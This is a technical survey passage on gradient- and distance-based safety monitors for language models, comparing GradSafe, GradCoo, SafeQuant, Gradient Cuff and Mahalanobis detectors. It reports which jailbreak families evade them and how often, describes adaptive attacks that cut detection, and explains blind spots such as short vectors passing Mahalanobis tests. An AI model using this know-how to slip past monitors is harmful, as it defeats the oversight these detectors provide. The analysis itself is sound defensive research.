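Results from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, support that prediction. They tested GradSafe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six kinds of jailbreak, and measured how many attacks got past the monitor and how many obtained a harmful answer with and without it.

| Attack | Let through by GradSafe | Successful, no monitor | Successful, with GradSafe |
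|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 61% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 78% | 13% | 13% |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| MultiJail (requests in Bengali) | 92% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 99% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| **Average** | **63%** | **10.0%** | **9.8%** |

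GradSafe flagged 390 of the 1,000 jailbreaks collected online, but nearly all of those would have failed against Llama-3 anyway. Without a monitor, 78 of the 1,000 succeeded, and with GradSafe 77 still did. If its flags had been unrelated to success, it would have stopped about 30 of those 78. It also flagged 58 of the 100 DrAttack prompts, but none of the ten that worked.

GradSafe's false-positive rate in this comparison averaged only 0.9% over four sets of harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks. The 0.25 threshold came from Llama-2.

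In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reset GradSafe's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that threshold, it caught 71% of GCG attacks, compared with 22% in the Llama-3 test. It also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Adding such prompts to its safe examples lowered that rate only to 8%, and recall fell to 67%.

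Gradient Cuff caught 90% of the attacks under the same conditions but flagged 12% of the alarming-sounding prompts. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing monitor, and in each paper the proposed monitor did best overall among the practical options.

Compute time and memory are also obstacles for gradient monitors. In the *SelfGrader* tests, GradSafe took 3.2 seconds per prompt and about 50 GB of extra GPU memory on Llama-3-8B. It ran out of memory on the three other models with published results, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

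### Adding "Sorry" as a second anchor

In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026) try to reduce GradSafe's false alarms by adding a second target reply. Their monitor computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry", compares each with unsafe references for the same word, and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. When it flags a prompt, it forces the model's reply to begin with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't". The reference set contains ten safe and ten unsafe prompts.

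The paper's reason for the second anchor is that a single threshold is brittle, since small shifts in calibration can greatly change the number of false alarms. It gives no reason for using cosine similarity, which it takes over from GradSafe. Its published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Test set | Monitor | Unsafe prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 10 of 200 | 32 of 250 |
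| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 18 of 200 | 15 of 250 |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 123 of 366 | 79 of 4,717 |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 100 of 366 | 129 of 4,717 |

The abstract reports a 52% reduction in false positives at comparable recall. This applies to XSTest, where misses rose from 10 to 18. On ToxicChat, the monitor caught 23 more unsafe prompts and produced 50 more false positives.

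The second anchor alone cannot explain the ToxicChat result. With everything else unchanged, a rule that requires two scores to pass cannot flag more prompts than a rule that requires one. The two-score rule flagged 395 prompts, compared with GradSafe's 322, so the larger reference set or the new thresholds must have contributed. The paper says that the thresholds come from the 20 reference prompts, but it also describes choosing thresholds from precision-recall curves on ToxicChat and XSTest. If the thresholds were chosen on these benchmarks, the results are too favourable.

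The outer product also limits how much information "Sorry" can add. The prompt's activations are the same whichever reply follows, so changing the target changes only the error signals. With a single position and a single reference prompt, each row's cosine would have the same absolute value for both targets, and only its sign could differ. Over many positions the two scores can differ more, but they are not independent checks. For instance, both versions flagged "How do I whittle a knife?"

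Chiniya and colleagues also tested newer and smaller models. On XSTest, recall ranged from 84.5% for Qwen3-1.7b to 93.5% for Llama-3.2-3b, so the method is not limited to Llama-2. They report a delay of 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token, compared with 3.2 seconds for GradSafe, although the hardware and models were different.

### One cosine per layer for detecting hallucinations

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) apply the same idea to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. For each question, they compute gradients with "Sure" or "Unfortunately" as the reply, regardless of what the model actually answered. They use one feed-forward matrix per layer and average the gradients of questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. For a new question, they compute one cosine per layer between its gradient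 and a reference, and a small trained network turns these cosines into a prediction.

Kamat and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it does not depend on gradient magnitude, which varies with sequence length and vocabulary. Sequence length can still affect cosine similarity, because extra tokens add their own outer products to the gradient and can change its direction.

Taking one cosine over a whole matrix avoids the sign problem of the separate rows. For a single position,

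$$\cos(\delta x^\top, \delta' x'^\top) = \cos(\delta, \delta')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

so the result is the product of the error similarity and the activation similarity. The same formula shows why the number of coordinates is a poor guide to concentration here. A feed-forward matrix of the size used in Llama-2 7B has about 45 million weights, and random vectors of that length would have cosines of 0 ± 0.00015. If the centred activations and error signals each had an effective dimension of 25, the spread would be 1/25, or 0.04, more than 250 times as large.

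The tests used four sets of questions and eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Grad Detect separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. On the TriviaQA questions, it beat semantic entropy, the best alternative, by 0.05 to 0.07 on every model. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, so it takes about ten times as much compute as generating a single answer, while Grad Detect takes roughly twice as much. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with an accuracy of 94% to 99%. This fits the GradSafe results, since declining resembles refusing.

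Grad Detect's AUROC was also about 0.1 higher than that of a classifier trained on activations. The paper attributes this to the richer information in gradients, but the activation classifier used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer. A fair test would use the same layers for both methods.

The paper's claim that the final five layers concentrate over 97% of the signal is also doubtful, because the first five layers alone kept 96% to 97% of the full accuracy, almost as much as the 98% to 99% kept by the final five alone. The layers therefore seem to carry largely the same information. A likely cause, described by Katz and colleagues, is that the error signal from the output travels back along the model's residual connections and contributes to the feed-forward gradients in every layer. A monitor that uses 32 layer cosines may have far fewer than 32 independent measurements.

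## What a monitor gains and loses by ignoring sign

GradCoo, which Yang and colleagues built to improve on GradSafe, removes the signs that GradSafe relies on. Removing signs makes weak similarities much harder to detect. GradCoo still ranked prompts slightly better than GradSafe on both benchmarks, but the published tests do not isolate the effect of removing signs.

### Three ways to remove signs

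A metric is sign-agnostic if it treats opposite signs as a match. A designer can take the absolute value of the cosine, square the cosine, or take the absolute value of every coordinate before computing it:

$$|\cos(x, r)|, \qquad \cos^2(x, r), \qquad \cos(|x|, |r|) = \frac{\sum_i |x_i|\,|r_i|}{\|x\|\,\|r\|}.$$

Take $x = (1, 2, 2)$ and $r = (2, -1, -2)$, which both have length 3. Their dot product is 2 − 2 − 4 = −4, so the cosine is −0.44, its absolute value 0.44 and its square 0.20. With coordinate-wise absolute values, the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and the similarity is 0.89. Changing the signs in $r$ shows how the three differ:

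| Stored vector | Cosine with $x$ | Absolute cosine | Squared cosine | Coordinate-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| (2, 1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| (2, −1, −2) | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| (−2, −1, −2) | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The absolute and squared cosines ignore only a reversal of the whole vector, while the coordinate-wise version ignores the sign of every coordinate and compares only which coordinates are large.

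For a single comparison, the absolute and squared cosines give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when a monitor averages over several components, because squaring gives more weight to a few strong matches. For example, cosines of 0.6 and 0 have a lower average than two cosines of 0.35 (0.30 against 0.35), but a higher average square (0.18 against 0.12).

### How GradCoo scores a prompt

GradCoo uses the coordinate-wise version. It takes GradSafe's four reference prompts, pairs each with "Sure", and averages the two unsafe gradients into one reference and the two safe gradients into another. It then splits each reference by model component, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Within each component, it divides the gradient by its standard deviation and takes the absolute value of every entry.

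GradCoo processes a new prompt's gradient with the same steps, then takes its dot products with the unsafe and safe references to get the similarities $s_u$ and $s_s$. It averages the ratio $s_u/(s_u + s_s)$ over all components.

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for differences in gradient size, which arise because differently worded prompts have different losses. The division affects the ratio only through the references, since the new prompt's scale cancels out. If the entries average about zero, the division also gives both references nearly the same length, so coordinate-wise cosines would give almost the same ratio.

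Signs still affect the references, because GradCoo averages the gradients before it removes the signs. If the two unsafe prompts have entries of 1 and −1 for the same weight, the reference entry is 0. If both have 1, it is 1.

### The argument from "directional bias"

Yang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity has a "directional bias". In their example, A is a safe prompt, B is an unsafe prompt, and C is a new unsafe prompt. C's gradient points in roughly the same direction as A's, so cosine similarity groups C with the safe prompt. If the monitor ignores sign, C's gradient resembles B's, and the monitor correctly groups C with the unsafe prompt. The example is hypothetical, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often real prompts behave this way.

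The mathematics does allow for such cases. Suppose each gradient entry is normally distributed around zero with an unpredictable sign, and its typical size is $\sigma_i$ for the new prompt and $\tau_i$ for the reference. The ordinary cosine then averages zero, but the coordinate-wise similarity is about

$$\cos(|x|, |r|) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\cos(\sigma, \tau).$$

For example, unsafe prompts might have gradient entries three times as large as the rest in one quarter of the weights, and safe prompts in a different quarter. An unsafe prompt then has a similarity of 0.64 to the unsafe reference and 0.42 to the safe one, which gives a GradCoo score of 0.60. A safe prompt gets a GradCoo score of 0.40. GradCoo would therefore easily separate prompts that a monitor using the ordinary cosine could not.

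### A high baseline and a flat response

The gain disappears if safe and unsafe prompts have large entries in the same places. Unrelated vectors then have a coordinate-wise similarity of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, instead of zero, because removing signs gives all vectors a common mean. This common mean distorts similarity in the same way as the shared directions in raw activations.

If matching entries are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, which is roughly the ordinary cosine, the similarity without signs is

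$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1 - \rho^2} + \rho \arcsin \rho\right).$$

*Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 2* (2026) traces this classical result back to Sheppard's arcsine formula. The last column below shows the GradCoo score if the prompt is unrelated to the safe reference.

| Correlation with the unsafe reference | Coordinate-wise similarity | GradCoo score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.500 |
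| 0.05 or −0.05 | 0.637 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 or −0.2 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.718 | 0.530 |
| 0.8 or −0.8 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| 1 or −1 | 1.000 | 0.611 |

The coordinate-wise similarity hardly rises when the correlation is small. This is a bigger problem than the high baseline, because a designer can set the threshold above the baseline. The similarity grows by about $\rho^2/\pi$, so the 5% signal from the earlier example adds only 0.0008. In 4,096 dimensions, the similarities of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of 0.0068, so the signal is only 0.12 standard deviations above the noise. With the ordinary cosine, the same signal was 3.2 standard deviations above it. Subtracting the common mean after taking absolute values removes the baseline but increases the signal to only 0.14 standard deviations.

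To detect this signal as clearly as the ordinary cosine does, the coordinate-wise version would need about three million independent coordinates. One attention head in Llama-2 7B has about two million weights, which sounds nearly sufficient. But for a single token position, the gradient is the outer product of an error signal $\delta$ and an activation $x$, so its entries are far from independent. The coordinate-wise similarity of two such gradients is

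$$\cos(|\delta|, |\delta'|)\,\cos(|x|, |x'|).$$

If the $\delta$ and $x$ vectors of two gradients are unrelated and normally distributed, ignoring sign gives a baseline similarity of $(2/\pi)^2$, or about 0.41. The noise around that baseline depends on the thousands of coordinates in $\delta$ and $x$ instead of the millions of weights. GradCoo's good results therefore probably come from strong similarities or from differences in which entries are large.

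Taking the absolute value of the whole cosine weakens a monitor much less. In 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine of unrelated vectors averages 0.012, and a 5% signal still scores about 0.05. The main drawback is that strongly negative cosines also set off alarms, which doubles the false-alarm rate at a given threshold.

### When the sign separates compliance from refusal

A small gradient descent step on one example lowers the loss on a second example if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative.

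Consider a model that begins its reply to a prompt with "Sure" with probability $p$, and otherwise with "Sorry". The gradients for the two replies are

$$g_{\text{Sure}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad g_{\text{Sorry}} = \frac{\nabla p}{1 - p}.$$

In this case, the gradients for compliance and refusal point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1, but every sign-agnostic similarity between them is 1. A monitor that ignored sign and computed gradients from the model's actual replies could not distinguish compliance from refusal. GradCoo avoids this particular problem by pairing every prompt with a compliant reply.

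Some signs are still informative when the reply is fixed. On a slice that GradSafe selects, unsafe prompts might have a cosine of 0.6 with the reference and safe prompts a cosine of −0.6. The sign would separate the two groups perfectly, but the absolute cosine is 0.6 for both, so a sign-agnostic metric could not use that slice to distinguish them.

Fine-tuning research gives evidence that this kind of opposition occurs in real models. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) measured the cosine between the gradient from a user's training data and the gradient from examples of safe behaviour, typically refusals. The cosine was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, and it fell steadily as the harmful share rose, to −0.05 at a quarter and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports negative dot products between user and safety gradients in a large fraction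 of fine-tuning steps.

The absolute cosine would still rise from 0.02 to 0.16 in the SafeGrad experiment, but data that reinforced refusals could produce the same 0.16. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate before computing the cosine would make the change even harder to detect, because under the normal model the similarity would rise only from 0.637 to 0.645.

The sign can be informative for activations too. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares the outputs of model components with a direction associated with refusing. In several attention heads, the cosine was positive on harmful prompts and moved towards zero or below it on harmless ones. Taking the absolute value would preserve a drop to zero but hide a change such as 0.2 to −0.2. For feed-forward blocks, the cosine was mostly positive on both kinds of prompt, so ignoring sign would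 make little difference.

### Misses by GradCoo and GradSafe

Yang and colleagues compared GradCoo with GradSafe's published results, using Llama-2-7b-chat for both. GradCoo had a higher AUPRC on both ToxicChat (0.789 versus 0.755) and XSTest (0.955 versus 0.936). The counts below are calculated from rounded precision and recall, so the ToxicChat counts may be off by one or two.

| Test set | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Unsafe prompts missed | False alarms |
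|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 0.667 | 0.753 | 122 of 366 | 80 of 4,717 |
| ToxicChat | GradCoo | 0.779 | 0.714 | 81 of 366 | 114 of 4,717 |
| XSTest | GradSafe | 0.950 | 0.856 | 10 of 200 | 32 of 250 |
| XSTest | GradCoo | 0.925 | 0.889 | 15 of 200 | 23 of 250 |

On ToxicChat, GradCoo caught about 41 more unsafe prompts but raised 34 more false alarms. On XSTest, it missed five more unsafe prompts and raised nine fewer false alarms. A difference of five prompts out of 200 could easily be chance. The ToxicChat difference is too large to be chance, though some of it may come from how each monitor's threshold was set. The higher AUPRC suggests that the ranking also improved.

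GradCoo ignores sign, but it also uses the whole gradient instead of selected slices, and its score includes a comparison with safe prompts, which GradSafe uses only to select slices. Any of these differences from GradSafe could account for the gain.

### Why the ablation does not settle the question

Yang and colleagues also tested GradCoo on XSTest with parts of the method removed:

| Version | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
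|---|---|---|---|
| Full GradCoo | 0.955 | 0.889 | 0.925 |
| Without absolute values | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Without normalisation | 0.571 | 0.607 | 0.786 |
| Without either | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.738 |

They conclude that removing directional bias is critical. But with the signs restored, the dot products can be negative, and $s_u/(s_u + s_s)$ no longer works as a score. If $s_u = 0.020$ and $s_s = -0.019$, the score is 20, but if $s_s$ drops to $-0.021$, the score is −20. Similarities of $s_u = -0.02$ and $s_s = -0.01$ give 0.67, the same as 0.02 and 0.01, so a prompt that points away from the unsafe reference can look unsafe.

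Averaging over components does not help. If $s_u$ and $s_s$ are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, half of the component scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The scores follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that the average of a thousand independent scores is spread as widely as a single score.

The drop from 0.955 to 0.575 therefore reflects both the failure of the ratio and any benefit from ignoring sign. GradSafe's 0.936 on the same test shows that signed gradients can work well. A fairer ablation would keep the signs and replace the ratio with a score that allows negative values, such as the difference between the cosines, $s_u - s_s$.

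The result without normalisation is also puzzling. When the absolute values remain, rescaling a reference doesn't change how a component ranks prompts, only how much that component contributes to the average. That effect seems too small to lower AUPRC to 0.571. Rounding errors in very small gradients could be the cause. The software may also normalise each reference prompt's gradient before averaging the two, in which case removing that step would let one prompt dominate the other.

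### Other models, replies and references

GradCoo also worked with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-It. The baseline was to ask the same model whether each prompt was safe. Across the three models, the baseline's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on XSTest ranged from 61.5% to 76.0%, and GradCoo's were 11 to 33 points higher. The lowest baseline score is no better than flagging every prompt in XSTest as unsafe, which also gives an F1 of 61.5%.

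The gain was greater in the larger Qwen-2.5 models. It was slight at 3 billion parameters and below, 11.5 points at 7 billion, and 14.3 points at 14 billion. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to separate safe from unsafe gradient patterns.

None of these tests included GradSafe on the same models, so they do not show whether ignoring sign helps outside Llama-2. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* found GradSafe close to random on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it used conversations with several turns, so its result is not directly comparable with GradCoo's on XSTest, which consists of short single prompts.

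GradCoo's AUPRC on XSTest stayed between 0.940 and 0.960 across six compliant target replies, from "Yes" to "Sure, I would be delighted to assist you". GradCoo was also stable when Yang and colleagues drew different reference prompts from GradSafe's pool. The standard deviation was below 1% with one to six pairs of prompts, compared with about 4% for GradSafe with two random unsafe prompts. Being less sensitive to the choice of references helps a monitor that has so few of them, whether or not this stability comes from ignoring sign.

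### Reducing gradients to a map of large entries

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) discards the sign of each gradient entry and most of the information about its size. The monitor pairs each prompt with "Sure" and stacks the gradient matrices from the model's last five layers. In each row, it sets the 200 entries with the largest absolute values to 1 and the rest to 0. A clustering step compresses this binary mask, and a support vector machine trained on labelled prompts classifies the result as safe or unsafe.

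If a row has 4,096 entries, two unrelated masks share about 5% of their marked positions, so the baseline is far below 0.64. But this does not make weak correlations easier to detect, because a correlation of 0.05 between the underlying gradients raises the overlap by only about 0.09 standard deviations, slightly less than it raises the coordinate-wise similarity. Masks suit cases where safe and unsafe prompts have their largest entries in different places. For a single token position, all rows from the same weight matrix would have the same mask, since each row is a multiple of the same vector.

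Padakandla and colleagues also tested a version that picks 200 random positions in each row and keeps the gradient values with their signs. They used Llama-2-7B for ToxicChat and XSTest, and Llama-3-8B for the other two sets. WildJailbreak contains persuasive and role-play prompts, and WordGame prompts replace harmful words with harmless ones and supply a key.

| Test set | GradSafe recall / precision | Random positions, signs kept | SafeQuant masks |
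|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| WordGame | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.82 |

SafeQuant missed far fewer unsafe prompts than GradSafe on three of the four sets, but missed more on XSTest. Much of its advantage probably comes from training on hundreds of labelled WildJailbreak and WordGame prompts, whereas GradSafe used four reference prompts. On WildJailbreak, the version with random positions and signs caught slightly more unsafe prompts than the masks did.

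Xie and colleagues also trained a classifier on GradSafe's cosines, using ToxicChat's training set, which allows a fairer comparison with SafeQuant. The classifier's recall was 0.872, about the same as SafeQuant's 0.86, but its precision was only 0.62 compared with 0.85, so it would have raised roughly three times as many false alarms.

SafeQuant was also 86% to 97% accurate on WordGame prompts from categories of harm missing from its training data. But all WordGame prompts share a template, so the training data already contained the same attack on other topics. Padakandla and colleagues also chose the number of marked entries and the clustering settings based on accuracy on WordGame, which may have inflated these results.

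The masks beat the random version on ToxicChat and WordGame, but the two versions use different entries, and only one keeps the values. To isolate the effect of sign, a test would have to mark the same 200 entries as +1 or −1 and compare the result with the unsigned mask.

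## What a monitor gains and loses by using vector length

Two gradients that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, even if one is a hundred times as long as the other. Dot products and distances also depend on length. Length often reflects something unrelated to safety, such as the amount of text, and ignoring it in those cases improves detection. In other cases, length distinguishes unsafe inputs from safe ones. Most measurements of these effects come from text retrieval and image classifiers, not from safety monitors.

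The dot product shows where length enters:

$$x \cdot r = \|x\|\,\|r\|\cos(x, r).$$

With a single stored reference $r$, the factor $\|r\|$ is the same for every input, so among inputs with equal positive cosines, the longest scores highest. When a monitor picks the best match from many references, the input's length doesn't affect which one is picked, but the monitor picks long references too often.

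### Long texts with large gradients

A search through a language model's training data shows how much damage this can do. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) looked for the training texts that most influenced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. It compared the gradient for each of about 5,400 facts with the gradients of all 365 million passages in the training data.

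The top ten results included a supporting passage for only 1.5% of facts with the dot product, compared with 39.3% with cosine similarity. The dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages instead.

A passage's gradient is a sum with one term per token. If the terms are unrelated, a passage with 100 times as many tokens has a gradient about 10 times as long, and if they share a direction, the factor can approach 100. Suppose a relevant passage's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the fact's gradient, and an irrelevant passage's gradient has a cosine of only 0.02 but is 20 times as long. The irrelevant passage then has the larger dot product with the fact's gradient, by a ratio of 0.4 to 0.3.

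Chang and colleagues also searched 19.6 million single sentences from Wikipedia. Scaling the gradients to unit length helped again, but less than it did for full passages, probably because single sentences vary less in length. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, rose from 0.064 to 0.266 for single sentences and from 0.003 to 0.252 for full passages.

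Scaling vectors to unit length did not fully solve the problem. Some long or repetitive passages still ranked at the top, and Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements in one passage can add up to a high similarity.

Monitors that pair every prompt with "Sure" should be less affected by this, because they always compute the loss on the same short reply. A monitor that computed gradients for whole replies or conversations would have the same problem as the search.

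### Short vectors that are close to everything

Distances can fail in the opposite way. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a detector for images of things that an image classifier has not learned to recognise. The detector flags a new image if its feature vector is far from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the feature vectors of the training images.

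With its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector wrongly accepted 38.5% of foreign images after all vectors were scaled to unit length. The paper reports a 61.05% improvement from scaling. The detector must therefore have accepted about 99% of foreign images without scaling, whether the 61.05% is a difference in percentage points or a relative reduction.

In this network, normal images had longer vectors than foreign ones. Suppose normal vectors have length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with their nearest neighbours. The distance between neighbours is then

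$$\sqrt{100 + 100 - 2 \times 10 \times 10 \times 0.5} = 10.$$

A foreign vector of length 4 with a cosine of only 0.3 is 9.6 from the same neighbour, so it looks more normal than the normal image. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, the normal image is correctly closer, at a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.18 for the foreign one.

### Gradient length as a sign of a jailbreak

Gradient Cuff, an early jailbreak detector, uses the length of a gradient and ignores its direction. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) defined a model's refusal loss as the probability that it does not refuse a prompt, and found that this probability tends to change more steeply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones. For example, a slightly altered jailbreak may fail, but a slightly altered request for a cake recipe still gets an answer.

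The detector has two steps. In the first, it samples ten replies to the prompt and checks them for typical refusal phrases. It rejects the prompt if $f$, the share of replies that are not refusals, is below one half.

If the prompt passes, the detector estimates the gradient of $f$ with respect to the prompt's embedding, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. It adds a small random vector to every token's embedding, samples ten more replies, and repeats this with ten different random vectors $u_i$:

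$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(e + 0.02\,u_i) - f(e)}{0.02}\; u_i.$$

Here $e$ is the original embedding. The detector rejects a prompt if the length $\|g\|$ exceeds a threshold. This can require sampling 110 replies per prompt. The detector needs only harmless prompts to set the threshold, and no stored unsafe examples.

Hu and colleagues tested two models from 2023 against six kinds of jailbreak:

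| Model | Step 1 only: caught / false alarms | Both steps: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% / 1.2% | 88.3% / 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 29.6% / 0.8% | 74.3% / 3.4% |

On both models, the length test caught a little over 60% of the jailbreaks that had passed the first step. The test set contained only 100 harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rates are rough estimates.

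The researchers also adapted three of the attacks to evade the detector. On Vicuna, one adapted attack cut the detection rate from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of attack and model, detection fell by about five percentage points or less.

If all 110 replies to a jailbreak comply, every estimate of $f$ is 1 and the estimated gradient is exactly zero, as it is for a harmless prompt, so the formula can't distinguish the two. The detector therefore works best on jailbreaks that sometimes fail. For those, $\|g\|$ is above zero even if the small changes to the embedding have no real effect, because the number of refusals in a batch of ten varies by chance. One extra refusal in ten changes the fraction in the formula by 5. Part of what Gradient Cuff measures may therefore be how much the model's replies to the same prompt vary between refusing and complying.

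### Why short vectors can pass a Mahalanobis test

Mahalanobis distance depends on length in a less obvious way. For several groups of normal examples with means $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the usual score is the squared distance to the nearest group:

$$d_M^2(x) = \min_c\, (x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_c).$$

Write the input as $x = \ell u$, where $\ell$ is its length and $u$ its direction. The squared distance to one group is then

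$$\ell^2\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u \;-\; 2\ell\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c.$$

As $\ell$ shrinks, the first two terms vanish. The last term does not contain $u$, so all very short vectors get nearly the same score, whatever their content. They pass if the origin lies close enough to one of the groups.

Take vectors with 1,000 coordinates. If the normal data follow a normal distribution, their squared distances are about 1,000 ± 45, and a threshold of 1,107 gives 1% false alarms. Suppose the origin has a squared distance of 300, and a foreign input has a score of 1,500 at its full length, with a middle term of zero. At 80% of that length, its score is

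$$300 + 0.8^2 \times 1{,}200 = 1{,}068,$$

which is below the threshold and looks quite ordinary. At half length the score is 600, far lower than any normal input would get. A monitor with a lower limit as well as an upper one would catch the half-length input but still miss the one at 80%.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested a detector on vectors from an image classifier called SwinV2. They multiplied the vectors of foreign images by a constant and left the normal ones unchanged. When they doubled the lengths, the detector caught every foreign image. At about half length it missed them all, and it still missed them when they shrank the vectors to zero.

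Some images, such as black or single-colour pictures, produce short vectors without any manipulation because they cause little activity in the network. The detector often classifies them as normal, although a person would spot them at once. In 17 tests with such artificial images, the SwinV2 detector failed ten, meaning it accepted more than 10% of the images in each. A detector on another model failed 14.

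This failure depends on where the origin lies relative to the data. In the earlier example of activations with a large common mean, the squared length of the mean was 9 and the noise energy was 1. If that noise is spread equally across all 4,096 directions, the origin has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36,864, while normal inputs score about 4,096. A very short activation lies near the origin, so it would set off the alarm. The result for image classifiers therefore may not carry over to a language model. A designer can check whether a monitor has this failure by computing its score for an all-zero vector.

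### Scaling to unit length before measuring distance

Müller and Hein propose a fix, Mahalanobis++, which divides every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. They compared it with the ordinary version on 44 image classifiers and five collections of foreign images, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. They call the share of foreign images accepted a false-positive rate because normal images are their positive class, but for a safety monitor, accepted foreign images would be misses.

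| Image classifier | Foreign images missed, raw vectors | Foreign images missed, unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2, base size | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Vision transformer, base size, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Vision transformer, large, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Scaling vectors to unit length helped in 41 of 44 models. It also eliminated all failures on artificial images in the three models for which the main paper gives results. The improved detector still missed about a third of foreign images on average.

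The reason for the improvement is partly that real vectors vary in length more than the method assumes. If the vectors in a group followed a normal distribution, their lengths would concentrate around

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|\mu_c\|^2}.$$

In SwinV2, vector lengths varied widely within and between groups. Groups also differed in how much they spread, so the shared covariance matrix fitted many of them badly. The detector wrongly rejected normal images from 634 of the 1,000 groups before scaling and from 728 after it. A safety monitor with the same fault could raise most of its false alarms on a limited range of harmless topics.

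The two "augreg" transformers in the table are exceptions, where scaling made detection slightly worse. They support this explanation because their vectors already had similar lengths and fitted the assumed distribution well, so scaling had little to correct. It may have worsened detection by removing some useful information.

Müller and Hein also found that natural foreign images often had longer vectors than normal images, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues observed. A designer therefore can't assume that unusual inputs have shorter or longer vectors without measuring them in the model being monitored.

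### Choosing how much length to keep

A designer can also keep part of the variation in length. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, transform each vector $z$ by

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}, \qquad \|\phi_\beta(z)\| = \|z\|^{1-\beta}.$$

The direction stays the same, and $\beta$ controls the length. Two vectors of length 4 and 9 change as follows:

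| $\beta$ | Length 4 becomes | Length 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 81 |
| 0 (raw vectors) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (unit length) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, and a value above 1 reverses them, so that the longest vectors become the shortest.

The best value varied widely between models and between collections of foreign images. A designer who has no foreign examples can't find it by trial and error, so Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from normal data alone. For each value on a grid from −2 to 2, they estimate the local intrinsic dimension $m(\beta)$ from distances to the 50 nearest neighbours. They also measure $s(\beta)$, the slope at which the logarithm of the variance falls from the largest principal direction within groups to the smallest. They then plot

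$$P(\beta) = m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$$

and pick the most pronounced peak or trough inside the grid.

This rule's justification is mainly empirical. In a comparison of different models using raw vectors, a lower product went with better detection. Yet when $\beta$ varies within one model, the rule usually selects a peak. The comparison between models need not determine the best value of $\beta$ within a model.

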